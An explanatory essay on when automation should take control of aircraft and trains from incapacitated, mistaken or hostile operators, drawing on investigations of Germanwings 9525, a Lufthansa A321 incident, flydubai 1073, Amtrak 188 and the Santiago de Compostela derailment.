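# When a machine takes control from a failing pilot, driver or captain

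## Operators who fail and machines that can step in

A vehicle's human operator must stay conscious, pay attention, understand the situation and intend to arrive safely. Occasionally one of these conditions fails while the vehicle still works. A pilot may have a seizure, a train driver may lose track of the route, or a helmsman may misread a console. The other people aboard can rarely do anything about it, because they have no controls, often cannot reach the operator, and may not know that anything is wrong. In some of these situations, a machine could still stop the train or land the aircraft. A takeover occurs when a machine assumes control from the operator without the operator requesting it at that moment.

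Three accidents show how operators can fail. France's air accident investigation agency established in BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) that the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, alone behind a locked cockpit door, set the autopilot to descend and flew a working Airbus A320 into the French Alps with 150 people aboard. Seven weeks later, a passenger train in Philadelphia took a 50 mph curve at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight, according to *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 188* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On 21 August 2017, the helmsman of the destroyer USS John S. McCain believed that the ship had lost its steering, though it worked throughout. Ten sailors died when the ship crossed the path of a tanker near Singapore. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019)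 explains the accident.

### Four kinds of failure

An operator may be unable to act, inattentive, mistaken or hostile, and a remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another.

An incapacitated operator cannot act, for example because they are unconscious, ill or asleep. A loud enough alarm will wake a sleeping operator, but it cannot end a seizure. On 17 February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people aboard had a seizure 36 seconds after the captain left for the lavatory. Spain's air accident investigation body, CIAIAC, reconstructed what followed in *Incident occurred on 17 February 2024 to aircraft Airbus A321* (2024). Within 46 seconds, the co-pilot had unknowingly switched off one of the flight control computers and pushed the right rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons. Both actions set off warnings, but nobody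 in the cockpit could respond. An air traffic controller called three times without an answer. The captain came back, tried the ordinary door code five times, then used the emergency code. By the time the door opened, the aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with no one supervising it. The captain diverted to Madrid and landed safely.

An incapacitated operator may still move the controls. In European records CIAIAC found three other flights on which a suddenly incapacitated pilot had pushed against the controls, and on two of them this disconnected the autopilot. In all three, a second pilot took control at once. A second pilot is aviation's standard remedy, and it mostly works. The investigators counted 287 in-flight incapacitations in the European database for 2019 to 2024, and according to the studies they reviewed, most such events pose no serious risk to the flight. An incapacitated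 operator needs a substitute and, apart from occasional convulsive movements, will not resist one.

A dysfunctional operator, by contrast, can still act but endangers those aboard through confusion, error or intent. The mildest form is inattention. Human factors researchers often divide situation awareness, a person's grasp of events, into three levels: perceiving the critical facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses these levels to classify drivers' failures. A distracted driver fails at the first level, for example by looking elsewhere and not responding when the car ahead brakes hard. A warning may be enough in this case if it leaves the driver time to react.

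A mistaken operator is alert but acts on a false picture of the situation, which is a failure of the second level. The Philadelphia train driver had been listening to radio reports of rocks hitting other trains and was accelerating in the belief that the train had passed the sharp curve and had a long straight ahead, according to the public broadcaster WHYY's *NTSB: Amtrak 188 engineer distracted by radio reports*. Warnings are less dependable against this kind of error because the same false picture shapes how the operator interprets them. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, notes that drivers sometimes disregard an alert because they interpret it in a reasonable but wrong way. The machine may therefore have to block or reverse what the operator is doing, which people like less than being helped. In driving-simulator experiments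 that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to. They did not fully accept one that stopped them from making a dangerous lane change, even though the computer never made an error in the simulator.

A hostile operator intends to cause the crash, so warnings don't help, and the operator will turn off any automatic system that can be turned off. The cockpit door on the Germanwings aircraft had an emergency code so that the cabin crew could reach pilots who had collapsed. Once the code is entered, the door unlocks if nobody inside responds within 15 seconds. But a conscious pilot can override the code by moving a switch to LOCK, as BEA explains, because the same door also has to keep hijackers out. The code therefore gave no protection against a hostile pilot.

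From outside, a pilot who is incapacitated and one who is deliberately crashing the aircraft can look much the same. In both the Lufthansa and Germanwings cases, the cockpit door stayed shut and controllers' calls went unanswered. The difference was in the flight path. The Lufthansa aircraft held its altitude and route, while the Germanwings aircraft descended towards mountains.

### From a warning to a lockout

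Designers can give a machine more or less power to intervene. The weakest intervention is a warning, which leaves all control with the operator. For example, a car's pre-crash system tightens the seat belt and sounds an alert for the driver to brake when the car closes too quickly on the one ahead.

The next kind of intervention is a protection limit, a bound on speed, attitude or path that the machine enforces while the operator keeps control within it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives the example of positive train control, an American system that prevents train drivers from taking curves at high speed.

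A temporary correction goes further, because the machine acts itself and then gives control back. If the driver ignores the pre-crash alert or responds late, the same system applies the brakes. According to Inagaki, the whole episode lasts several seconds, too little time for the driver to assess what the car is doing and override it.

In a takeover to a safe end state, the machine keeps control until the vehicle no longer needs an operator, such as when a train has stopped, a car is parked at the roadside or an aircraft has landed. Small aircraft can already carry such a system. According to Hirschman (2022), Garmin's autoland selects an airport and lands the aeroplane there if the pilot is incapacitated.

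A lockout is a takeover that the operator cannot cancel, which means the operator cannot take control back from the machine. The only everyday approximation is the alcohol ignition interlock, which tests the driver's breath and keeps the car from starting if the reading is too high. This is relatively easy because a parked car is already in a safe end state, whereas a lockout at 38,000 feet would have to bring the aircraft to one.

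These steps differ mainly in how much control the machine takes. Whether the operator can cancel is partly a separate matter, since an operator might be able to end a half-hour takeover by pressing a button but be unable to cancel a two-second correction. Inagaki distinguishes hard protection, which the driver cannot override, from soft protection, which the driver can. In the lane-change case, a car with hard protection ignores the steering input for a while. With soft protection, the wheel only becomes stiffer, and a driver who is sure of the manoeuvre can still turn it.

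The main reason to stop at the weaker steps is that machines make mistakes. A machine may take control from an operator who was controlling the vehicle safely (a false takeover) or leave control with one who has failed (a missed takeover). The stronger a false intervention is, the more harm it can do. An unneeded warning is a nuisance, but unneeded emergency braking may get the car hit from behind, as Inagaki and Sheridan point out, and locking out a healthy pilot would exclude the one person aboard who could correct the machine's mistake.

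### What an autopilot does

Airliners already have an autopilot that can fly them for hours, but its task is narrow, which is why it flew the Germanwings aircraft into the ground. The two-axis autopilot common in light aircraft, described in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automated Flight Control*, controls pitch and roll. It can hold a heading and an altitude, or follow a programmed course from the navigation system. An airliner's autopilot does more, but it too moves the controls to meet targets set by the crew. To descend in an A320, for instance, a pilot can select an altitude below the present one and pull the selector knob. The autopilot then adjusts the aircraft's attitude to hold the target speed, while the automatic throttle brings the engines back to idle.

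Nothing in that sequence checks whether the new altitude is sensible. The A320's selector accepts values as low as 100 feet, and the Germanwings co-pilot could choose that value over the Alps. A separate system sounded a terrain warning for the last 25 seconds, according to BEA, but the autopilot stayed engaged until impact.

The Germanwings aircraft crashed because its autopilot followed the targets it was given, and the Lufthansa aircraft survived for the same reason. The Lufthansa autopilot could not detect a seizure, but it kept following the last targets a healthy crew had set, which happened to be safe. It also corrected the five-degree roll and two-degree turn caused by the kick on the rudder pedal. However, a hard enough push on the pedals disconnects the autopilot. CIAIAC put the necessary force at 450 to 500 newtons, and the co-pilot applied 488. Disconnection makes sense when a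 pilot wants to fly by hand, but if a convulsion causes it, nobody is flying the aircraft.

### The rule that the human has final authority

The autopilot yields to its crew under a general design rule that the human has final authority over the automation. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett, whose 2017 talk appears in Volpe's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), described the usual arrangement as the computer serving as aide and the human as supervisor. She estimated that a pilot flies by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight and acts as a manager for the rest. American certification guidance quoted in the Federal Register (1999) accordingly calls for at least one pilot to monitor the aeroplane and its autopilot at all times. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly obliges drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

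Two arguments support the rule. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) holds that people must be able to take full control of the automation because they are responsible for the outcome even while it is in control. The second argument comes from the control engineer Claire Tomlin, who told the forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *Autonomy on Land and Sea and in the Air and Space* (2018), "We don't know how to automate against all the things that could possibly happen," so a certified pilot stays on board to deal with whatever the programmers missed.

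Both arguments depend on the human being able and willing to use the authority well. Inagaki and Sheridan object mainly on this point. They argue that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited, and that a machine that has detected a clear failure should not always have to stand by. Shneiderman, a prominent advocate of human control, also warns against too much of it because it "allows people to make deadly mistakes". Shneiderman's example of too much machine control is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic trim system depended on a single sensor and whose pilots were not trained to override it.

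In these cases, the argument from responsibility is weaker than Tomlin's, because an unconscious pilot cannot exercise responsibility and a hostile one has renounced it. Tomlin's still applies, because a machine that takes over will meet the same unforeseen events without a capable human to fall back on. That is a reason to hold the machine to a high standard before letting it act.

### The parts of a takeover

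A common scheme, which Shneiderman takes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, divides automated work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a takeover, the first two stages amount to detection, which means establishing from the operator's behaviour and the vehicle's path that the operator has failed. On the Lufthansa flight, the evidence was available within minutes in the pedal force, the disabled computer and the unanswered calls, but no one was in a position to combine it. The third stage is deciding whether to take over, which means weighing the chance of a false takeover against that of a missed one. The fourth is control, the physical ability to work the brakes, rudder or throttle, if necessary against the operator's own inputs.

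A takeover has three further parts outside the four stages. It needs a safe end state, which is far easier to find for a train than for an airliner over mountains. Its designers must also decide whether the operator can cancel it, which would protect a healthy pilot from a faulty machine but also let a hostile pilot override a working one. Finally, the takeover must be authorised before the journey begins, because an operator who has collapsed cannot consent and a hostile one would refuse. This standing authorisation comes from the law, the certifying authority, the owner or the operator, and allows the machine to take over under stated conditions.

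## Germanwings 9525 and other pilots who attacked their own flights

Medical standards for airline pilots depend on having two pilots in the cockpit. The 1% rule, as aviation doctors call it, allows a pilot up to a 1% chance of becoming incapacitated in a given year because a colleague can take over. In its report on Germanwings 9525, BEA points out that this arrangement fails if the second pilot is out of the cockpit or the first is deliberately endangering the aircraft. Both were true on that flight. On flydubai flight 1073, in September 2026, both pilots were in the cockpit, and according to prosecutors the co-pilot attacked the captain with an axe. A machine that could have saved one of these flights might not have helped on the other.

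### The Germanwings descent, step by step

Flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf at 9:00 on 24 March 2015 (times are UTC, an hour behind local time) and levelled off at 38,000 feet at 9:27. The co-pilot was flying. At 9:30:08 the captain told him that he was leaving the cockpit and asked him to take over the radio. Sixteen seconds later the cockpit door opened, then closed. The aircraft's door system senses whether the door is open, but captains leave the cockpit on many flights, and only knowledge of the co-pilot's intentions would have made the captain's exit look dangerous.

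At 9:30:53 the co-pilot changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. A second later the aircraft began to descend and its engines went back to idle. From then on, its computers stored the target altitude as well as the aircraft's position and planned route. A machine would also have needed the height of the ground ahead to recognise the danger, and a rule that no crew has good reason to descend towards a target altitude below the ground.

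The altitude setting alone would have been a poor trigger. On the flight into Barcelona that morning, while the captain was again out of the cockpit, the co-pilot had selected 100 feet for three seconds and later for most of a period of nearly two minutes. The autopilot was in a mode where these settings did not affect the flight path, and the aircraft landed normally. BEA thinks he may have been rehearsing. A machine that reacted only to the setting would have taken over an aircraft that was where controllers wanted it. Taking over would have been justified with this pilot, but the machine would also have taken over from one who had turned the knob too far by mistake. The setting is much stronger evidence once the aircraft is descending towards it.

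Air traffic controllers could also have used the selected altitude. The A320's transponder sent it to the ground and French civil radars could receive it, but in March 2015 the controllers' screens did not yet display it. They could see that the aircraft was descending but not that its selected altitude was 100 feet.

At 9:33:12, the co-pilot began setting the target speed himself instead of leaving it to the flight management computer. Over the next two minutes he changed it about ten times, ending at 350 knots, the highest value the selector accepts. The rate of descent varied between 1,700 and 5,000 feet per minute and then averaged about 3,500. A crew that has lost cabin pressure also descends fast with the engines at idle, so a machine would have had to rule out a pressure loss. It could have done so with equipment already on board, because the door lock's control unit includes two sensors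 that monitor cockpit pressure for sudden changes.

The speed changes also help with a harder problem, telling a hostile pilot from an unconscious one. Either could have left the calls unanswered. A pilot who had collapsed might knock a control once, but would not keep adjusting a speed target.

The controller in Marseille first noticed something wrong as the aircraft passed 30,000 feet, and at 9:33:47 asked the crew which level they were cleared for. The control centre called eleven times in all, on three frequencies. French air defence called three times, and the crew of another aircraft called once. The crew answered none of these calls. To use that as a warning, a machine would have had to pick out the flight's call sign from spoken radio traffic and notice that no reply followed.

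Signals from the cabin would have been easier to use because they were already electrical. The door buzzer sounded for one second at 9:34:31, about four minutes after the captain left. Starting at 9:35:04, somebody called the cockpit four times on the cabin interphone. A machine connected to both systems could have detected that people outside were trying to reach a pilot who did not respond.

What happened at the door is less clear. The BEA believes that the single buzz came from the ordinary access code, because the emergency code would have sounded the buzzer continuously. Moving the switch to LOCK also disables the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot can renew this as often as he likes. That would explain why no second buzz followed, though the investigators could not identify the sound of the switch on the cockpit recording.

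The recorder picked up knocking from 9:35:32 and violent blows on the door from 9:39:30. The co-pilot's sidestick began to move slightly at almost the same time as the first blow and continued for about half a minute. The movements were too small to disconnect the autopilot and had no effect on the flight path. They would have been little help to a machine in judging whether he was conscious, since the unconscious Lufthansa co-pilot pushed much harder on his rudder pedal.

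At 9:40:41 the ground proximity warning system began calling "Terrain, Terrain, Pull Up, Pull Up", and it continued until the aircraft struck the mountainside at 9:41:06. The co-pilot was still breathing seven seconds before the impact. The system had calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, but it could only sound an alarm. Some fighter aircraft have automatic ground-collision avoidance, which connects such a calculation to the flight controls.

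The plane crashed a little over ten minutes after the co-pilot turned the altitude knob. A machine that combined the low target altitude with the actual descent and the ground ahead could have identified the danger within the first minute or so. Calls and door signals would have strengthened the evidence about three minutes later. Keeping control of the aircraft after a takeover would have been harder than detecting the danger, because the co-pilot was conscious, determined and sitting at the switches.

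### Why the protection limits did not engage

The A320 has protection limits on its speed and attitude, but the descent stayed inside them. The co-pilot's final speed target of 350 knots was the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and the autopilot held it at around 345. BEA calls the manoeuvre "a continuous and controlled descent on autopilot", and apart from where it was heading, it resembled a routine airliner descent. The limits stop a pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft, but they do not restrict where it goes, so a pilot can fly into a mountain without reaching any of them.

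Enforcing a minimum height above the ground on the autopilot would have blocked this method. Another pilot had done the same thing sixteen months earlier. On 29 November 2013, the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight, alone in the cockpit, selected a series of altitudes that took the aircraft down to the ground in Namibia, while someone knocked and called from outside. Thirty-three people died.

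But a pilot can also disconnect the autopilot and push the nose down by hand. The captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight did so in 1994, killing 44. In 1999 the relief co-pilot of an EgyptAir Boeing 767 was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disengaged and the flight recorder recorded nose-down inputs. The captain returned and tried to recover the aircraft, asking the co-pilot to pull with him, but the co-pilot kept making nose-down inputs. The aircraft hit the Atlantic with 217 people aboard. According to BEA, investigators could not determine the co-pilot's reasons. A machine meant to stop this would have to limit manual flying as well, and could then overrule a pilot who had a good reason to descend steeply.

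### What BEA recommended and what regulators changed

BEA concentrated on how the co-pilot came to be flying. He had interrupted his training in 2008 because of severe depression, and from July 2009 he held a medical certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned. In December 2014 he developed symptoms that may have been the start of a psychotic depressive episode. On 10 March 2015 a private physician diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Two days later the same physician gave him a sick note for 19 days, which included the day of the crash. He did not give the note to Germanwings, and no doctor informed the authorities.

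European rules relied on pilots to report such problems themselves, but the co-pilot had strong reasons not to. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his insurance would pay him a single sum of €58,799 if he permanently lost his fitness to fly, with nothing for lost income. He also stood to lose a career he had wanted badly. BEA adds that self-reporting depends on a pilot's judgement, so it is less reliable when an illness affects that judgement. His doctors also had reasons to stay silent, because under German law they could face up to a year in prison for breaching confidentiality, and the law did not clearly define the "imminent danger" that would excuse a breach.

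Most of the eleven recommendations follow from this history. BEA asked EASA, the European aviation safety agency, to require follow-up conditions, possibly including psychiatric evaluations, for pilots with a history of mental illness. It also wanted peer support for pilots, better protection against the financial effects of losing a licence, and rules allowing pilots to fly on antidepressants under medical supervision. It recommended that the World Health Organization and the European Commission develop clear rules requiring doctors to inform authorities when a patient's health is very likely to endanger the public, with legal protection for doctors who do. BEA wanted German doctors to receive guidelines without waiting for European action.

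BEA did not ask for extensive psychiatric testing of every pilot. The specialists it consulted considered sudden psychosis too rare and unpredictable for this to work, and pilots can often hide an illness. But the investigators argued that the acceptable risk of a dangerous mental disorder should be at least a hundred times lower than the 1% allowed for physical incapacitation, because a second pilot offers much less protection against it. They conceded that this target of 0.01% might be difficult to reach. Better medical checks may reduce the risk but are unlikely to meet the target, and this is the best argument in the report for some further barrier in the aircraft.

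On 27 March 2015, three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would come in whenever a pilot went out. The attendant could open the door to let the pilot back in, and BEA thought that having someone else there might interrupt the narrowed thinking common in a suicidal person. But BEA also recognised that an extra person is a security risk, and that suicidal pilots had crashed planes with a fully trained colleague beside them. On the Royal Air Maroc flight, the co-pilot was present and could not counter the captain's actions. In 1982, a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the control column forward with both hands just before landing, at a height of 164 feet, and the co-pilot could not pull it back.

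An EASA task force recommended in July 2015 that airlines keep the two-person rule and that its benefits be evaluated after a year. German pilots' and flight attendants' unions were already suggesting that the rule be abolished. EASA relaxed its recommendation in 2016, letting airlines decide based on their own risk assessments, and the Lufthansa group's airlines dropped the rule in 2017. The medical reforms lasted longer, and in 2018 the European Union adopted rules requiring airlines to have pilots psychologically assessed before they start flying for the airline and to give them access to a support programme.

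BEA did not discuss automatic takeover in its analysis or recommend it. The technical changes it considered all concerned the cockpit door: letting crew members open it with fingerprints, giving a key to a pilot leaving the cockpit, and moving the door back so that the lavatory lay inside the secure area. It recommended none of these, because they would weaken security against attackers in the cabin, which it judged the greater threat, or add cost for little benefit. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," the investigators wrote. After its own review of pilots' mental health, the American FAA listed aircraft design among the things it might change, but did not name any system.

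### The attack on flydubai 1073

Flydubai flight 1073 took off from Dubai for Tel Aviv at 03:05 GMT on 30 September 2026 with 182 people aboard, most of them Israelis. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Inside FlyDubai's 4-hour ordeal* includes a timeline that the Associated Press compiled from flight-tracking websites. At 05:21:09 the Boeing 737 MAX 8 began to descend from 34,000 feet, and 91 seconds later it was at 16,600 feet. It then climbed, dropped to 15,000 feet by 05:24:29, and stayed at about that height until its landing approach.

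Individual values in this record may be wrong. One entry has the aircraft climbing more than 5,000 feet in three seconds, which no airliner can do. Overall, though, the record shows a sudden plunge, which matches what people aboard experienced. One passenger said the drop felt like "massive turbulence" and saw people running to the front of the cabin (Cornwell and Obeid, 2026, *A pilot brawl, then a rapid descent*).

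Officials of three countries have attributed the emergency to an attack by the co-pilot. Israeli officials told reporters the day it happened that he had stabbed the captain to crash the aircraft. Saudi Arabia's interior ministry said its initial findings were that he had assaulted the captain and that both men were injured, according to Akhbaar 24's *Interior Ministry Reveals Initial Findings in flydubai Aircraft Incident* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, which leads the investigation, identified the weapon as the cockpit's crash axe and called the event a "terrorist attack", according to Deccan Chronicle's *UAE Says FlyDubai Co-pilot Attacked Captain with Cockpit's Crash Axe* (2026).

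Pavithran's *flydubai incident* reports the fullest official account, which the UAE's Attorney-General, Hamad Saif Al Shamsi, gave on 9 October. The co-pilot attacked the captain by surprise, and the captain fought back and tried to call for help. Another flydubai captain, who was on board to fly the return leg, saw the cockpit door opening and closing oddly. He entered with the access code and found the attack in progress. With a cabin crew member and several passengers, he rescued the captain and restrained the co-pilot. He and his own co-pilot then regained control, diverted and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. Early news reports credited "passengers" with saving the aircraft, which is consistent with this account because these two pilots were travelling as passengers. Al Bayan's *flydubai CEO: Full Official Investigation Under Way into Flight FZ 1073* (2026) reports that the airline's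 chief executive thanked its pilots for securing and landing the aircraft.

The physical attack is the best supported part of this account. A forensic examination found head injuries on the captain that matched an axe of that kind, and the Attorney-General said the witnesses' statements were consistent with it. The motive is still an allegation. Prosecutors say that the co-pilot planned to seize the aircraft and fly it into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport, and that he confessed to this in his lawyer's presence and claimed to have acted alone. As of early December 2026, accident investigators do not seem to have published a report comparable to BEA's.

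The cause of the dive is therefore uncertain. The co-pilot may have pushed the nose down deliberately, as the Israeli officials' account suggests. But a dive near the Saudi–Jordanian border would not have helped him reach Ben Gurion, if that was his aim, and it could instead have resulted from two men struggling among the controls. Data from the flight recorders should help to settle this.

### What each flight would have required of a machine

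During the Germanwings descent, a machine would have had more than ten minutes to intervene. The flydubai aircraft lost half its height in a minute and a half, an average of about 11,500 feet per minute. At that rate it would have reached sea level roughly three minutes after the descent began. A system that had to wait for radio calls to go unanswered or for approval from the ground would have acted too late. The crew sent its first emergency code at 05:28, almost seven minutes after the dive started, and the code for unlawful interference at 05:35, both after the aircraft had levelled off.

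The two flights would also have set off different alarms. A limit on the rate of descent might have detected the flydubai dive within seconds, but the Germanwings aircraft never descended unusually fast and would not have triggered it. Ground-collision avoidance could in principle have acted before the Germanwings aircraft hit the mountain, but the flydubai aircraft, at 15,000 feet, probably never came close enough to the ground to trigger it. A designer who worked only from the Germanwings report could easily build a system that would not have helped flydubai 1073.

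The two flights differ more in what should happen after the machine takes control. On the Germanwings flight, the only person at the controls was hostile, and the captain could not get into the cockpit. A machine would have had to lock the co-pilot out of the controls until the aircraft landed, or at least until someone opened the door. On flydubai 1073, help arrived within minutes. A machine would only have had to level the wings, stop the descent and hold the aircraft steady while the people aboard overpowered the attacker. It would then have had to hand control back, because two healthy pilots were ready to fly. A permanent lockout would have shut out the rescuers as well as the co-pilot, which could have killed everyone aboard unless the aircraft could land itself.

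The machine could not easily have determined when to hand back control, because the rescuing pilots used the same seats and controls as the attacker, and a request to resume manual flying would have looked the same from either. Their success also depended on the door code, which had been useless on the Germanwings flight. The flydubai captain was still in the cockpit and fighting, which may explain why nobody kept the door locked. His presence gave others the chance to end the attack, though it did not prevent it. That lends some support to the two-person rule, but a flight attendant facing an armed pilot would have a poor chance.

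If the prosecutors are right about the plan, the attack would also have been the hardest kind to detect. A co-pilot who had silently disabled the captain could have continued along the approved route towards Tel Aviv, answering the radio and descending when told to. A machine monitoring only the flight path would have detected nothing wrong until the aircraft turned away from the runway, very close to the terminal. To detect the attack earlier, it would have had to monitor the people in the cockpit.

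### How often pilots crash deliberately

Published counts come mostly from American records and mostly concern private flying. According to the review *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, pilot suicide accounted for 24 of 7,244 fatal aircraft accidents in the United States between 1993 and 2012, or 0.33%. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* reports a similar share, 6 of 1,292 fatal accidents, for the five years before the Germanwings crash and a slightly higher one, 3 of 454, for the two years after. With numbers this small, the rise could easily be due to chance.

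Only one passenger died in those nine crashes. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* describes fourteen more suicidal crashes from the years around 2001, all of them also in general aviation, the category that covers private and training flights. A typical case is a pilot alone in a small aircraft, so the 0.33% figure is a poor measure of the risk to airline passengers.

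For airlines, the most useful list is BEA's, compiled from its own records and those of the International Civil Aviation Organization. It contains twelve events from 1980 until the Germanwings crash in which a crew member deliberately endangered the flight, may have done so, or was seriously affected by a mental disorder. Nobody died in five of them. A sixth was a cargo crash in Alaska, after which tests found cocaine in the captain's body and antidepressants in the first officer's. The other six killed 423 people. Two of these six, the EgyptAir crash and the 1997 crash of a SilkAir Boeing 737, remain unexplained. The SilkAir plane's recorders stopped one after the other before it dived into an Indonesian river, and investigators found no technical fault that could account for the crash.

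Germanwings brings the total to seven deliberate or possibly deliberate airline crashes worldwide in 35 years, about one every five years. The true number may be higher, since BEA found that airlines and crews were reluctant to report such events and that court proceedings blocked access to some medical records. The list also excludes terrorist attacks, so flydubai 1073 would not qualify if the UAE's description is correct. CIAIAC counted 287 incapacitations in about six years of European records, so a takeover system on airliners would be needed for sick pilots much more often than for hostile ones.

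The same rarity makes hostile pilots hard to find by screening. In a survey cited by *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, 4.1% of airline pilots had recently had thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, and almost none of them will ever crash an aircraft. Grounding them all would remove thousands of safe pilots and lead others to hide such thoughts. What pilots tell people around them may be a better sign. Of the nine American pilots in the study of possible copycats, six had told someone they planned to die, five of them days before the flight.

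## Trains that enter curves too fast and the systems that brake them

A railway can often protect passengers from a failing driver without diagnosing the driver. The track fixes the route, so the driver mainly controls speed, and every curve has a speed above which a train will derail. A system that tracks the train's position and speed can calculate whether it will reach the next curve too fast and, if so, apply the brakes. Such systems were already in service when trains derailed near Santiago de Compostela in 2013 and in Philadelphia in 2015, but neither train had one supervising its approach to the curve.

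### Philadelphia: a driver who lost his place

Amtrak train 188 left Philadelphia's 30th Street Station for New York at 9:10 pm on 12 May 2015, with the driver alone in the cab. For six minutes he listened to a radio conversation between a dispatcher and the driver of a commuter train that had stopped after an object shattered its windscreen. According to the NTSB, he still kept to the speed limits, announced by radio that he was about to pass the stopped train, and sounded his horn in case its crew were on the track.

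He then slowed for a right-hand curve with a 65 mph limit. The limit rose to 80 mph after the curve, and he moved the throttle to full power. About 25 seconds later the train was doing 95 mph. He eased the throttle for a moment, opened it again, and entered the left-hand curve at Frankford Junction at 106 mph, where the limit was 50 mph. He applied the emergency brake, but three seconds later the train had slowed only to 102 mph, and it derailed. Eight passengers died, and 185 other people went to hospital.

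The driver's use of the throttle convinced investigators that he was conscious. He told them that he normally accelerated at full power and eased off as he neared his target speed, and the speed record fits that habit. A target of 110 mph would have been correct about two miles further on, where another right-hand curve leads onto a fast straight. The NTSB thinks he probably mistook the first right-hand curve for the second, though it also considered that he might have forgotten the curve between them. It was dark, and when he began to accelerate he could not yet see the bridge that usually reminded him to brake. He remembered nothing of those last minutes, so the explanation depends on the speed record and the track layout.

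The train's speed was much better evidence of danger than the driver's condition or behavior, which would have given a monitoring system little reason to brake. He was rested and sober, his phone was off, he had driven through this curve hundreds of times, and the way he was handling the controls would have been correct on a different stretch of track.

Amtrak's trains on this line already had automatic train control, which shows signals in the cab and brakes the train if the driver does not slow down when a signal requires it. When the signal was clear, only the locomotive's speed governor limited its speed, so nothing enforced the 80 mph limit. After a derailment in Boston in 1990, Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, the American rail safety regulator, had looked for curves where a driver who failed to slow down might derail. They found ten between Boston and Washington. At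 each one, Amtrak made the cab signal drop from clear to a 45 mph signal, which the equipment would enforce.

Frankford Junction had this protection for westbound trains only. They approached at up to 110 mph, and a train was likely to derail in the curve at 98 mph. Eastbound trains had an approach limit of 80 mph, so a train whose driver forgot to brake would still get through the curve. This reasoning did not allow for a driver who accelerated past the limit before the curve. After the accident, Amtrak added the missing signal change for eastbound trains with little technical difficulty, and the NTSB concluded that it would have prevented the derailment.

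### Santiago: a curve outside the supervised line

On 24 July 2013 a train from Madrid was approaching Santiago de Compostela at 199 km/h when the train manager rang the driver's work phone to ask which track the train could use at a later station. During the 100-second call, the train travelled 5.5 km and passed the signal where the driver usually began braking. He knew the curve was coming but applied the emergency brake only about 220 metres before it. The train derailed at 179 km/h where the limit was 80, and 80 people died, according to the Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013*. The driver had kept pressing the dead-man's pedal during the call, but the pedal tests only whether a driver responds, not whether he is paying attention to the track.

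All the signals had been green, meaning the track ahead was free. The 80 km/h limit was in the driver's timetable, and the trackside sign for it stood 45 metres past the start of the curve. The Spanish protection system ASFA monitored the train's speed and had sounded an alarm twice that evening when the train exceeded 201 km/h. But ASFA checked the speed against a general ceiling of 200 km/h and had no information about the curve.

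Most of the line also had the more capable European Train Control System (ETCS), but towards Santiago its coverage ended about four kilometres before the curve. ETCS was originally planned to reach the city's station, but the engineers moved the boundary because of a change of track gauge during construction. This train's ETCS was switched off anyway. The onboard and trackside equipment came from different manufacturers and was not fully compatible. Trains of this class sometimes missed the first transponders on the line and then ran for a fifth of the line without protection from either ETCS or ASFA. After a week of service in June 2012, the operator, Renfe, obtained permission to run them on ASFA alone.

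Either of these gaps alone would have left the curve unprotected. The commission argues that the shortened coverage had no direct bearing on the accident, because the train would have been running without ETCS anyway. It adds that switching ETCS on would not have limited the train's speed in the curve, because the coverage ended too early. Both statements are true, but the commission is using each gap to excuse the other. A working ETCS that covered the curve would have braked the train. Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, reports that most Spanish drivers believe an active system would have prevented the crash, but this is true only if the system had also covered the curve.

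Another reason to treat the commission's argument with caution is that its investigating team included the safety directors of Renfe and of Adif, which manages the track. Railway Technology reports that survivors and victims' associations have long objected to such arrangements.

The commission also suggests that ETCS might have helped by requiring the driver to press a button when the train left the supervised section, and braking the train if he didn't. But his behaviour during the call suggests that pressing a button would not have reminded him of the curve. Eight seconds into the call, he pressed a different button to acknowledge a gap in the power supply and carried on talking.

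The line's safety documents had identified the risk that a train running on ASFA might exceed a speed limit, and dealt with it in one sentence: "This risk shall be exported to the driver." About 90 trains a week used the line in 2012, half of them presumably towards Santiago, so around 3,700 trains had approached the curve in the 19 months since the line opened. Even if drivers were very reliable and forgot to brake only once in several thousand approaches, that much traffic would lead to a derailment within a couple of years. A report for the Spanish courts put the expected interval at about six months, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *Analysing the root causes of Spain's high speed derailment*. A senior driver at Renfe had assessed the curve as a hazard in December 2011. At least nine people in the company knew of this assessment, but there is no record that anyone passed it to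 the bodies responsible for safety.

### How a machine enforces a speed limit

In the United States, this kind of protection is called positive train control (PTC). US law defines it as a system that must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position. Several systems meet the definition. ETCS, a common European standard, does much the same job.

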